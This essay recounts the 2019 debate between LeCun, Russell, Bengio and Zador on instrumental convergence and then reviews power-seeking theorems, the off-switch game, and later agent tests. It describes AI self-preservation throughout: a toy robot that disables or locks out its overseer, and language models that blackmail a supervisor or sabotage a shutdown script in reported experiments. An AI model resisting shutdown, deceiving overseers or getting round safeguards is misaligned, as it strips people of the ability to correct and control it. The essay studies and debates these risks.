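In late September 2019 LeCun posted a link on Facebook to the *Scientific American* article he had written with Tony Zador, and several well-known AI researchers argued with him in the comments. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whose AI textbook is one of the most widely used, made the case against him. Zador defended the article. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, shared much of LeCun's optimism but thought the problem was harder than he did. Yoshua Bengio asked questions and tried to get the others to agree on what the dispute was about.

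LeCun and Russell had quarrelled before. LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator* scenario because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. In a 2017 interview with Vanity Fair, Russell called this "simply and mathematically false", because a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun complained in the 2019 thread that Russell had called him stupid. Russell (2017) also used the coffee example in a conference talk that January, and in his later lecture slides the robot reasons from fetching coffee to disabling its off-switch and using a Taser.

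This time a commenter named Elliot Olds raised the objection first. If people told a generally intelligent AI to make as much money as possible on the stock market, he wrote, it would resist any attempt to shut it down and try to become more powerful, because both would help it make money. Olds told LeCun he had never seen him address this point directly.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell supported Olds with an example that he called "trivial to construct" (the thread is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell described this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses among actions that lead to various results with known probabilities,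 and some results bring a reward. He wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch off the robot. The robot needs no hatred, wish for power or survival instinct to reach this plan.

Russell gave no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate his example. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. There is a 0.01 chance that the human will switch the robot off before it delivers, and pressing the button removes that chance. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward, meaning its average over many such errands, is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is better by 0.01, the chance that the human would have switched it off.

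In reply, LeCun proposed adding a safeguard to the objective, which in this example could be a penalty for pressing the button. With a penalty of 0.02, pressing yields only 0.98, so the robot does better to leave the human alone. Any penalty above 0.01 has the same effect.

A small penalty fails when the human most needs the safeguard. Suppose the robot is about to spill hot coffee on a baby, and the chance that the human will reach for the switch rises to 0.5. Waiting is now worth 0.5 and pressing the button is still worth 0.98, so the robot presses it. Engineers can fix this by setting the penalty above 1, the most the coffee can be worth. The robot will then never press the button, however likely the human is to reach for the switch.

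Unfortunately, the robot could also lock the kitchen door with the human on the other side. With the chance of a switch-off back at 0.01, the choices look like this:

| Action | Reward with no penalty | Reward with a penalty of 0.02 for the button |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Press the button | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lock the door | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The engineers can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot might then hide its off-switch or lie about where it is going. Each method needs its own penalty, and if the engineers miss one that reduces the robot's reward by less than 0.01, the best plan will use it. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, came closest to putting the objection in this form when he wrote in the thread that there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right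 objective in advance and putting it into the machine.

A better safeguard would penalise anything that makes the robot harder to switch off. That would cover both the locked door and the hidden switch, but it would also penalise the robot for walking faster, since a quick trip gives the human less time to reach the switch. The engineers would have to define which ways of avoiding a switch-off are acceptable. They might manage it, but the safeguard would no longer be one of the "simple terms" that LeCun had in mind.

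Zador raised a different objection to the example, questioning whether switching off the human is the best solution. Unless the robot is all-powerful, he argued, attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots". If we add this risk to the invented numbers, so that pressing the button brings a 5 per cent chance that other people will stop the robot before it delivers, pressing yields 0.95, which is worse than waiting. Russell replied that Zador had simply changed the problem, like someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador said he had meant that the murderous plan was a solution in the way that 642 and −638 are a solution to X + Y = 4, which is correct but not very natural.

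Russell's example refutes the inference in the *Scientific American* article, because it describes a machine that has a reason to disable people even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. But Zador is right that a toy problem can't show how often the best real-world plan would involve attacking anyone. He was less convincing about gentler plans. He suggested that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

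### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point, and LeCun gave five replies. He later called them a "partial list of escalating solutions", meant to work even if some of them failed.

LeCun wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. That is true in the example, because a robot that has already received its reward of 1 loses nothing by being switched off. But Russell's robot presses the button before it delivers the coffee, when it could still lose the reward. Some jobs also have no end: Olds's stock-market AI could always make more money, so it would always have a reason to stay switched on.

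LeCun seems to have had such jobs in mind when he went on to say that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Rossi agreed that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. Russell replied that people do so "all the time". He blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and treat it as everything they want. One of his examples was Google's photo software, which in 2015 labelled a picture of Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google had trained the software to minimise its total error, although some errors are far more hurtful than others.

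Nobody at Google wanted that result, and it could have happened without anyone there being stupid. LeCun is surely right that competent engineers will include the safeguards they can think of, but Russell's examples concern the ones they don't think of until something goes wrong. One answer to Rossi's question is that people might build a misaligned machine because they don't yet know how to build an aligned one. Rossi herself called value alignment "not easy" and "still a research challenge". In passages from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Russell predicts that more intelligent machines built on the standard model will pursue their objective "no matter how wrong it is". He would rather build machines that are uncertain what people want, and he argues that this uncertainty would give them a reason to let people switch them off (Russell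 2019).

LeCun next replied that engineers could correct an objective after seeing it cause trouble. He wrote that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to build in a way to add new terms to it. He compared this to education and law, which teach people to behave better than they would by instinct, and argued that correcting machines would be much easier. A law against theft can only threaten to punish a thief, but an engineer can rewrite a machine's objective directly. LeCun also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it.

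Bengio agreed that this is a real advantage over dealing with humans. But the coffee robot has the same reason to avoid correction as to avoid being switched off. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that its owner will change its objective from coffee to tea before it delivers. A robot that fetches tea delivers no coffee, so the change is worth 0 by its present objective, and the calculation is the same as before. Bengio raised a more general version of this worry, that AI systems might one day surpass people in ways that could "foil our attempts" to set their objectives.

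LeCun answered that in that case we could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, makes images such as pictures of faces, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from photographs. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. Bengio, who helped invent GANs, did not find the comparison very reassuring. He pointed out that if the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator ends up making only one kind of output, which reliably fools the discriminator. An AI that set objectives for other AIs could have similar blind spots, and a clever system might find them. Bengio concluded that much more research was needed, not that the idea was hopeless.

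LeCun's fourth reply was that even the most intelligent machine has a body of some kind, so it will be vulnerable to physical attack. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* records his exchanges with two other commenters on this point. Chris Rose asked what advantage superintelligence would give anyone in a fistfight. LeCun answered that heat limits how much computing power fits into a given space, and that energy and the speed of light limit communication inside it. He argued that a smarter machine will therefore have to be bigger and use more power, which makes it easier to attack. When Emilio Frangella objected that nobody could predict the behaviour of something so far beyond human intelligence, LeCun replied that a virus cannot predict what you will do either, but it can still kill you.

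Clever things often win in the end, even though stupid things can kill them. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before people wiped it out. A machine's size helps its attackers only if they know where it is and can destroy it without doing too much other damage. A program that runs in data centres in several countries can't be destroyed by attacking one place, and the same data centres may be running systems for hospitals and banks. In an earlier article in *Scientific American*, Russell had complained that people who propose simply switching off superintelligent machines talk as if the machines were too stupid to think of that possibility.

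LeCun proposed that, if all else failed, a second machine could be built solely to neutralise the first. Given similar computing resources, he wrote, the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He had suggested this on Facebook more than three years earlier, in a post that he labelled "not being really serious", but in 2019 he made the proposal without that label. In the earlier post, he explained that the malevolent machine would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world, while its opponent could spend everything on destroying it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, accepted that LeCun was not being serious and did not address the idea. He replied instead that the people LeCun was arguing with feared machines whose instrumental goals happen to harm people, not malevolent machines.

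Specialised machines beat general ones at chess, where both sides must follow the rules. In a real conflict nobody fixes the rules in advance, and a more general intelligence may win by doing something its opponent was not built to handle, just as a person losing to LeCun's 30-dollar chess gadget can take out its batteries. The condition about resources is also a big assumption. If instrumental convergence is right, a machine with a badly chosen objective would be gathering money and computing power well before anyone saw the need for a second machine.

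Somebody also has to choose the second machine's objective. Russell called the proposals for defence "frankly terrifying" and said that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that defensive robots would have weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that the robots would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AI systems, not humans. That limit would be sensible, but it's one more safeguard the engineers would have to get right.

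### Cars without brakes

LeCun compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which he thought nobody would be stupid enough to build. In his 2016 post, the car also had no seat belts and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He argued there that making robots that take over the world would take many stupid mistakes at once and no regard for safety.

The comparison with brakes is a good answer to the idea that engineers would build a powerful machine and forget about safety. But the purpose of brakes is clear, and a carmaker can test them on a track. No one has an equally good test for whether an objective leaves out something people care about. Unlike a car, the coffee robot also does better if it gets round its safeguards, which makes them much harder to build than brakes.

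Customers insist on brakes because the person who buys a car without them is likely to be the first to get hurt. With AI, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought or used the product. In a comment on a later debate involving LeCun, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that protection from existential threats is a common good, like clean air, so we should expect companies to supply too little of it. In the 2019 thread, Mallah made the related point that there is strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. LeCun could fairly answer that governments exist partly to deal with such problems. They made seat belts compulsory, for example, rather than relying only on engineers' good sense.

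### Facebook's click-through objective

Russell's main example of a badly chosen objective came from social media companies, including LeCun's employer, Facebook. They had built systems that chose posts for each user to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also taken measures against clickbait and now favoured posts shared by friends over posts directly from publishers. To LeCun, this showed that people solve the problem by changing an objective when they notice its bad effects.

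Russell wrote that LeCun's remarks supported Russell's own argument. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, he said, because they were the wrong objective. LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine. Facebook's system was not very intelligent, but Russell considered it very powerful because billions of people spent hours a day on it, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. He was glad that the company had been able to change the objective, but assumed that the new one was just as fixed.

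LeCun called the story "unremarkable". He wrote that companies and governments constantly set up incentives that turn out to have bad side effects, and then correct them.

Russell and LeCun could both use Facebook to support their case because they were answering different questions. Russell was asking whether competent people put bad objectives into powerful systems, and they clearly do. Facebook employed some of the best AI researchers in the world, including LeCun, which counts heavily against the claim that only "unbelievably stupid" people would make such a mistake. LeCun was asking whether people can correct the mistake afterwards, and at Facebook they could. But the system that chose the posts could not anticipate or prevent a change to its objective. The example is therefore little evidence about whether people could correct a machine that can plan, which is the kind LeCun expects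 them to build.

The correction also took years, and people were harmed before it came. Krueger noted that Facebook had been widely condemned for its role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and had acknowledged failing to act. It's hard to know how much of the blame belongs to an objective and how much to the people who ran the company. Still, fixing a problem later is a good answer only if a society can survive the damage done in the meantime.

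Russell also explained why such faults can be hard to see. He compared them to what economists call externalities, the side effects that a business does not pay for. A factory's smoke is fairly easy to measure and tax, but it's much harder to measure how far a system has changed what people believe or want. Russell warned that a system which learns by trial and error to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people, since one way to get more clicks is to change the people who click. Someone whose tastes have slowly shifted in this way may not complain, because she now likes what she sees.

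### Corporations and the climate

LeCun argued that designing objectives for powerful entities is nothing new. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give adults a reason not to steal. Laws even govern corporations and governments, which he described as "super-human and super-intelligent entities". He told Russell that the problems Russell described belonged to law, economics, policy and ethics, and had nothing to do with AI as such.

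Russell turned the comparison against LeCun, who had written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that many people consider climate change an existential or nearly existential threat, though nobody designed it to be one. People created corporations to maximise profit, and fossil-fuel companies became extremely powerful. According to Russell, these companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outmanoeuvred everybody else. He wrote that they lost the academic argument but "won in the real world".

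LeCun did not answer the climate example directly, but he had already conceded a similar point. When he listed the ways people deal with misaligned values, he admitted that controlling corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". If so, badly controlled institutions can threaten humanity's existence without anyone having designed them to, and he needs a reason to think machines are different.

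LeCun argued that engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while nobody can do that to an oil company. This is a real difference as long as the engineers keep their access to the machine. It's also too simple to blame the whole climate failure on one corporate objective, because oil companies sold people something they wanted very much, and millions of voters opposed higher fuel prices for their own reasons. But the climate example does show that people can foresee a danger for decades, know roughly how to reduce it, and still fail to do so because those who profit from it are powerful enough to block action.

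### The disagreement that remained

At one point LeCun suggested that the discussion was premature. He wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI with real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) put this remark at the top and asked how much effort a problem deserves when it is "only theoretical". Russell thought LeCun's argument was very weak. He replied that we don't need to know how a future machine will achieve its objective to see that a machine better at achieving the wrong objective will be worse for us.

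LeCun answered that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained the systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they could not depart from their original behaviour. Some programs could find new strategies in games and simple simulations, but they learned too slowly to be practical in the real world. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but the argument was about timing and gives no reason to think that autonomous machines would be safe once built.

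About halfway through the thread, Bengio tried to sum up the dispute, which he thought came down to whether people could handle the problem of misaligned values. He was not sure they could, though he found it reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant the death of everyone on Earth, it would equal, on average, about eight million deaths. A person could therefore accept LeCun's optimism almost completely and still want to spend a lot of money on the problem.

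Bengio worried that even if there are ways to keep AI safe, someone may not use them, out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. The others had mostly passed over this risk. LeCun's replies were mainly about what competent designers would do. They are less reassuring about incompetent or reckless designers, apart from his proposal to build machines that would neutralise bad ones.

Near the end, LeCun listed four points on which he thought he and Russell might agree:

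1. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
2. People must therefore be able to update objectives.
3. They must update them whenever bad effects appear.
4. There should be an easy way to train the finer details of an objective by interacting with the machine, much as people bring up children.

This is much milder than "unbelievably stupid". In his first point, LeCun accepts that well-meaning, competent people will sometimes get an objective wrong, which is most of what Russell had been trying to establish. LeCun then said he thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system that was powerful enough to be an existential threat and had a badly designed objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

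The "somehow" suggests that LeCun found it hard to imagine how an objective could become impossible to modify. One way is that a machine that can plan may protect its objective for the same reason the coffee robot protects its off-switch. Bengio replied to the list with a slightly different worry. As agents become smarter, he wrote, they can more easily exploit the gaps in their objectives, and as they become more powerful, each mistake does more damage. Even if people could still correct the machine, they might not have enough time or warning to do it.

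## What later theory says about instrumental goals

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else one could explain why orangutans, which are not social animals, show no urge to dominate. No one answered this remark at the time. If he is right, the coffee robot has a reason to protect itself, but one too weak to worry about.

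An instrumental goal gets its strength from the goal it serves. When the robot had a 1 in 100 chance of losing its coffee, stopping the human was worth only a hundredth of a coffee. LeCun is right that this is much less than the goal itself. But a weak reason is enough when nothing opposes it, just as a shopper choosing between two identical supermarkets will go to the one that is ten metres closer. The reason also gets stronger as the threat grows, and if the human is certain to switch the robot off, stopping her is worth the whole coffee. So LeCun's remark holds only for a machine that cares enough about something else to outweigh its subgoals.

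Animals seem to fit his remark. Evolution gave them hunger, so they don't have to work out that they need food. People, too, often feel built-in motives more strongly than instrumental ones, which is why they jump at harmless spiders and put off saving for a pension. But this may only show that animals and people are poor planners. An orangutan can't work out that it would eat better if it controlled the whole forest. A machine that plans much better than people do would probably follow its instrumental goals more consistently.

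### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically and had not finished when the Facebook debate began. About two months later, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented what they called the first formal theory of the subject in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited Zador and LeCun's article for the view that fears of power-seeking machines come from reading human traits into them.

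The theory is about optimal policies. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and an optimal one earns an agent as much reward as possible. Suppose a robot has to choose between a red door, which leads to one room, and a blue door, which leads to three, and then stays permanently in the room it picks. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one that gives the most reward, the blue door is the right choice three times in four.

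Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by taking many possible reward functions and averaging the best result the agent could get under each. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot behind the red door gets 0.5 on average. Behind the blue door it can take the best of three rooms, which averages 0.75, so the blue door gives it more power. The full definition is

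POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, γ is how much it values later rewards compared with earlier ones, V\* is the most reward it can get from s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit when the agent cares about the distant future.

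The word "tend" also has an exact meaning. Suppose the rewards for the four rooms are 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms, and in 18 of these the 10 is behind the blue door. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for any set of rewards, it is the better choice in at least as many assignments as the other action is.

The same reasoning applies if the red door is replaced with an off-switch. A machine that is switched off stays in one state forever. If staying on would let it settle in any of 999 other states, being off would be the best outcome in only 1 of every 1,000 shuffles. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. For most reward functions, the player does better to avoid a ghost that would end the game immediately, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's real score. The theorem therefore extends Russell's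 point against Zador and LeCun's article from a single objective to most possible objectives.

More power isn't always worth having. Suppose a green door leads directly to two of the three rooms behind the blue door. The blue door still gives more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is the slower way to those two rooms. If the robot must choose between the doors and is even slightly impatient, it should take the blue one only when its goal is the third room, which is one time in three.

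The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cover only perfect planners that can see everything relevant in a simplified world. The paper leaves open when such planners would take power away from others, and it states that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent machines will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the theory to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their goals can redirect their choices.

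Turner has since called it a misconception to treat a reward function as the goal of the machine trained with it. Rewards gradually change a machine during training, and it may not end up pursuing them. This makes the theorems a weaker guide to today's AI. They fit LeCun's proposed machines better, because those would search for the actions that best satisfy an explicit objective.

LeCun's best reply is that engineers don't choose objectives by shuffling them. Most orderings of a recipe's steps would ruin the dish, but that doesn't make cooking dangerous. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't show how hard this is, so they leave open LeCun's claim that engineers can easily prevent a machine from resisting shutdown.

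### Turner's review of the 2019 debate

More than a year after the Facebook debate, Turner reviewed it and called it "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he complained that nobody on either side had seen that they should be arguing about how likely it is that seeking power will be a machine's best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek it. The answer depends on the machine's environment and on what objective people expect it to have.

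This is a fair criticism of both sides. Neither Russell nor LeCun said how common objectives like the coffee robot's are among those competent engineers might choose. Bengio came closest when he suggested a 99.9 per cent chance of success.

Turner cited LeCun's remark about orangutans as an example of bad reasoning, but a reader found it insightful and asked what was wrong with it. Turner replied that LeCun "claims too much". He granted that orangutans are some evidence that a fairly intelligent mind need not seek power, but said there could be other reasons why they don't. They might behave differently if they were much more intelligent, or engineers might find minds like theirs hard to copy. He then offered a better version of the argument. Some animals seek power and others don't, and engineers will be trying to build machines that don't, so why expect the machines to turn out like humans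 and not like orangutans? He came to think he had been too hard on the remark.

Another reader drew the opposite lesson, that power-seeking may be hard to get rid of. Even male orangutans, which seem unusually docile, fight one another and sometimes die as a result. Researchers have found wounds and missing fingers on wild males, which supports this reader's description. But orangutans evolved without anyone trying to make them peaceful, so their fights are weak evidence of what engineers could achieve if they tried.

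### What the philosophers dispute

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that machines are likely to overpower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
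3. Many are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future permanently.

The argument for existential threat depends on the third claim. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Thorstad (2024) had earlier set out five problems with the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. They often prove something weaker than the third claim, such as a tendency to keep options open. They treat machines as clever enough to defeat humanity but model their minds with simple methods that psychologists find inadequate even for people. They assume almost nothing about the designers, who will be trying to avoid disaster. They do not show that the dangers would remain after simple technical fixes.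 And they often assume that machines will lack moral understanding or motivation.

The objection about designers is the strongest and the most useful to LeCun. The objections about simple minds and missing morals do less damage to Turner's theorem than they seem to, because it covers every possible assignment of rewards to states, including those that punish any state in which people have lost control. A machine with such a reward function could be very wise and decent. The theorem implies only that these functions are rare among the ways of shuffling rewards across states, so the question is again how easily designers can find one.

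Thorstad also examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever this helps it elsewhere. It also strips a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. For example, if the agent could lose at most 10 units of value by ruining the region where humans live, a gain of 11 elsewhere would be enough. Thorstad answers that designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources to people. But the agent would use them for whatever it values in that region, which might not be what the people there want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a mismatch because human preferences are complicated, though Thorstad says their theorems don't show this.

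Thorstad suggests a fix that LeCun might like. The agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by that probability. An action worth 1,000 with only a 1 per cent chance of being judged non-catastrophic would then count for 10. This is the kind of simple term in the objective that LeCun promised, but how well it works depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is.

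Thorstad is also less worried than Russell about badly chosen goals. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put this to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that machines will understand what people mean. But as Thorstad notes, a machine can understand a moral reason without acting on it, and a chatbot's answer doesn't show what an agent would do with a laboratory. LeCun would also find this reply awkward to use, because it relies on what language models have learned from human writing, and he doesn't expect advanced machines to be language models.

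Gallow reached a narrower result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He used decision theory to ask which choices a rational agent would favour if its desires were picked at random, and found a bias towards leaving less to chance. For example, an agent that can choose soup, salad or a coin toss between them never has a reason to prefer the toss to both. He also found a bias towards preserving one's present desires and, as Thorstad reports, one towards keeping options open. Thorstad argues that if little is known about an agent's designers, Gallow's result supports only these three biases, and not gaining resources or improving oneself, which are also on Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

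Gallow's result helps LeCun by shortening the list of instrumental goals, but the bias towards preserving desires is a problem for him, because he counts on engineers being able to change a machine's objective. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) offer him some help in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. But a switch to tea would still be a failure by the coffee robot's current objective, so the robot would avoid it whether or not accepting it would be irrational.

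Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds that the leading accounts, including the idea that promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, do not support dangerous convergence.

Boudry, whose reply to Hendrycks compared AI to domesticated animals, makes a case close to LeCun's in an essay for Human Progress. He points out that no chess program resists when someone unplugs it just before checkmate, although it can't checkmate anyone once it is off. He thinks engineers should always give AI conditional goals, such as doing a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the AI's reward to zero.

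The chess program is a good example of a capable system with no urge to survive, but it searches only moves on the board, none of which affects the plug. The machines LeCun wants to build would plan in the physical world, where they could move the plug. Boudry's rule against resistance would also need a definition of resistance, which was the difficulty with the penalties for the coffee robot.

### The off-switch game

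Russell would rather give the machine a reason to leave the human in control of the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, models this as a simple game. A robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait, so that she can switch it off if she objects. Carrying out the plan is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

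Suppose the robot is tidying a bedroom and finds a box of old letters. It assigns a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she treasures them, in which case throwing them out is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision, she will let it throw the letters out if she wants them gone and stop it if she treasures them, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

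The same reasoning works for any beliefs about U. A robot that decides alone can get at best max(E[U], 0), because it must choose between acting and switching off before it knows U. A robot that waits for an owner who knows what she wants gets E[max(U, 0)], because she lets it act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn something useful from the owner's decision.

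This fails if the robot is too sure of itself and the owner makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off-switch. The letters show how the two conditions interact:

| Robot's confidence that she wants the letters gone | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 1 time in 10 |
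|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot does better to wait only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. That is sensible when the robot's confidence is justified, but if it is 95 per cent sure and mistaken, it will ignore an owner who errs one time in ten, and the letters will be gone. The robot also has less reason to wait as it learns more about her and becomes more certain, so the safeguard weakens over time unless the robot stays properly aware of what it might have wrong.

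The result also requires the robot to treat the owner's decision as evidence. If it sees her as a random hazard, like lightning, that might switch it off, it learns nothing by waiting and never does better than by deciding alone. In the 2019 thread, Russell drew the broader lesson that machines should leave alone parts of the world whose value to people is unclear. Bengio liked this approach and described it as staying on a conservative course.

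### Uncertain objectives and updatable ones

LeCun also wants people to be able to correct a machine by editing its objective or training part of it. But a machine of the kind he describes could still treat its present objective as final until someone changes it. It would then have a reason to prevent the change, just as the coffee robot has a reason to prevent being switched off. Russell's robot has only one lasting aim, to do what its owner wants, and a correction helps it do that better.

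The two ideas could work together. Engineers could build LeCun's trainable part as the machine's best guess about what people want, and have the machine treat people's corrections as evidence. They could also keep the power to edit the objective directly, which would help if a machine like Russell's became confident in a wrong guess. They wouldn't have to persuade the machine to accept an edit, but they would still have to be able to make it, and a machine that is sure it knows better has a reason to stop them.

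## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

In 2019 LeCun could fairly say that almost no AI system was autonomous, and that it was too early to argue about what one might do. Since then companies have turned language models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser and a command line, giving them tasks in plain English, and letting them choose their own steps. Researchers can now test some of what LeCun and Russell could only argue about. If dangerous goals have to be designed in, an agent given an ordinary task should not blackmail its boss, sabotage its own shutdown or break into another company's computers.

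### Blackmail and shutdown

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave 16 language models from several companies access to email at invented firms. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which the emails reveal that a supervisor plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and any conflict between its goal and the company's, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

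Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran a simpler test. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using the same command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

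This is close to Russell's example of the coffee robot. The models had a maths task, and the shutdown would have interrupted it. Thorstad does not find the result surprising, since nobody had given the models any indication that the shutdown took priority over the maths.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. This cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers explained that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

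One instruction was enough to prevent such behaviour in GPT-5, which LeCun could take as support for his claim that "simple terms" are enough. But a similar instruction mostly failed with Grok 4, and the researchers learned this only by trying it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure what to do rather than determined to survive. They told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. That is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because a model with that wish would hardly become more cooperative on learning that it would be replaced.

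Their finding weakens the case for a survival instinct, but an agent can still disable its shutdown script out of confusion, and people often give unclear instructions. The finding also suggests that clearer instructions could solve much of the problem, at least with these models. Thorstad adds that the test involved a single harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one of the 13 models.

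### A warning from ape-language research

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had broader doubts. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), they compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. When Nim wanted an orange, he seemed to produce signs almost at random until he got it.

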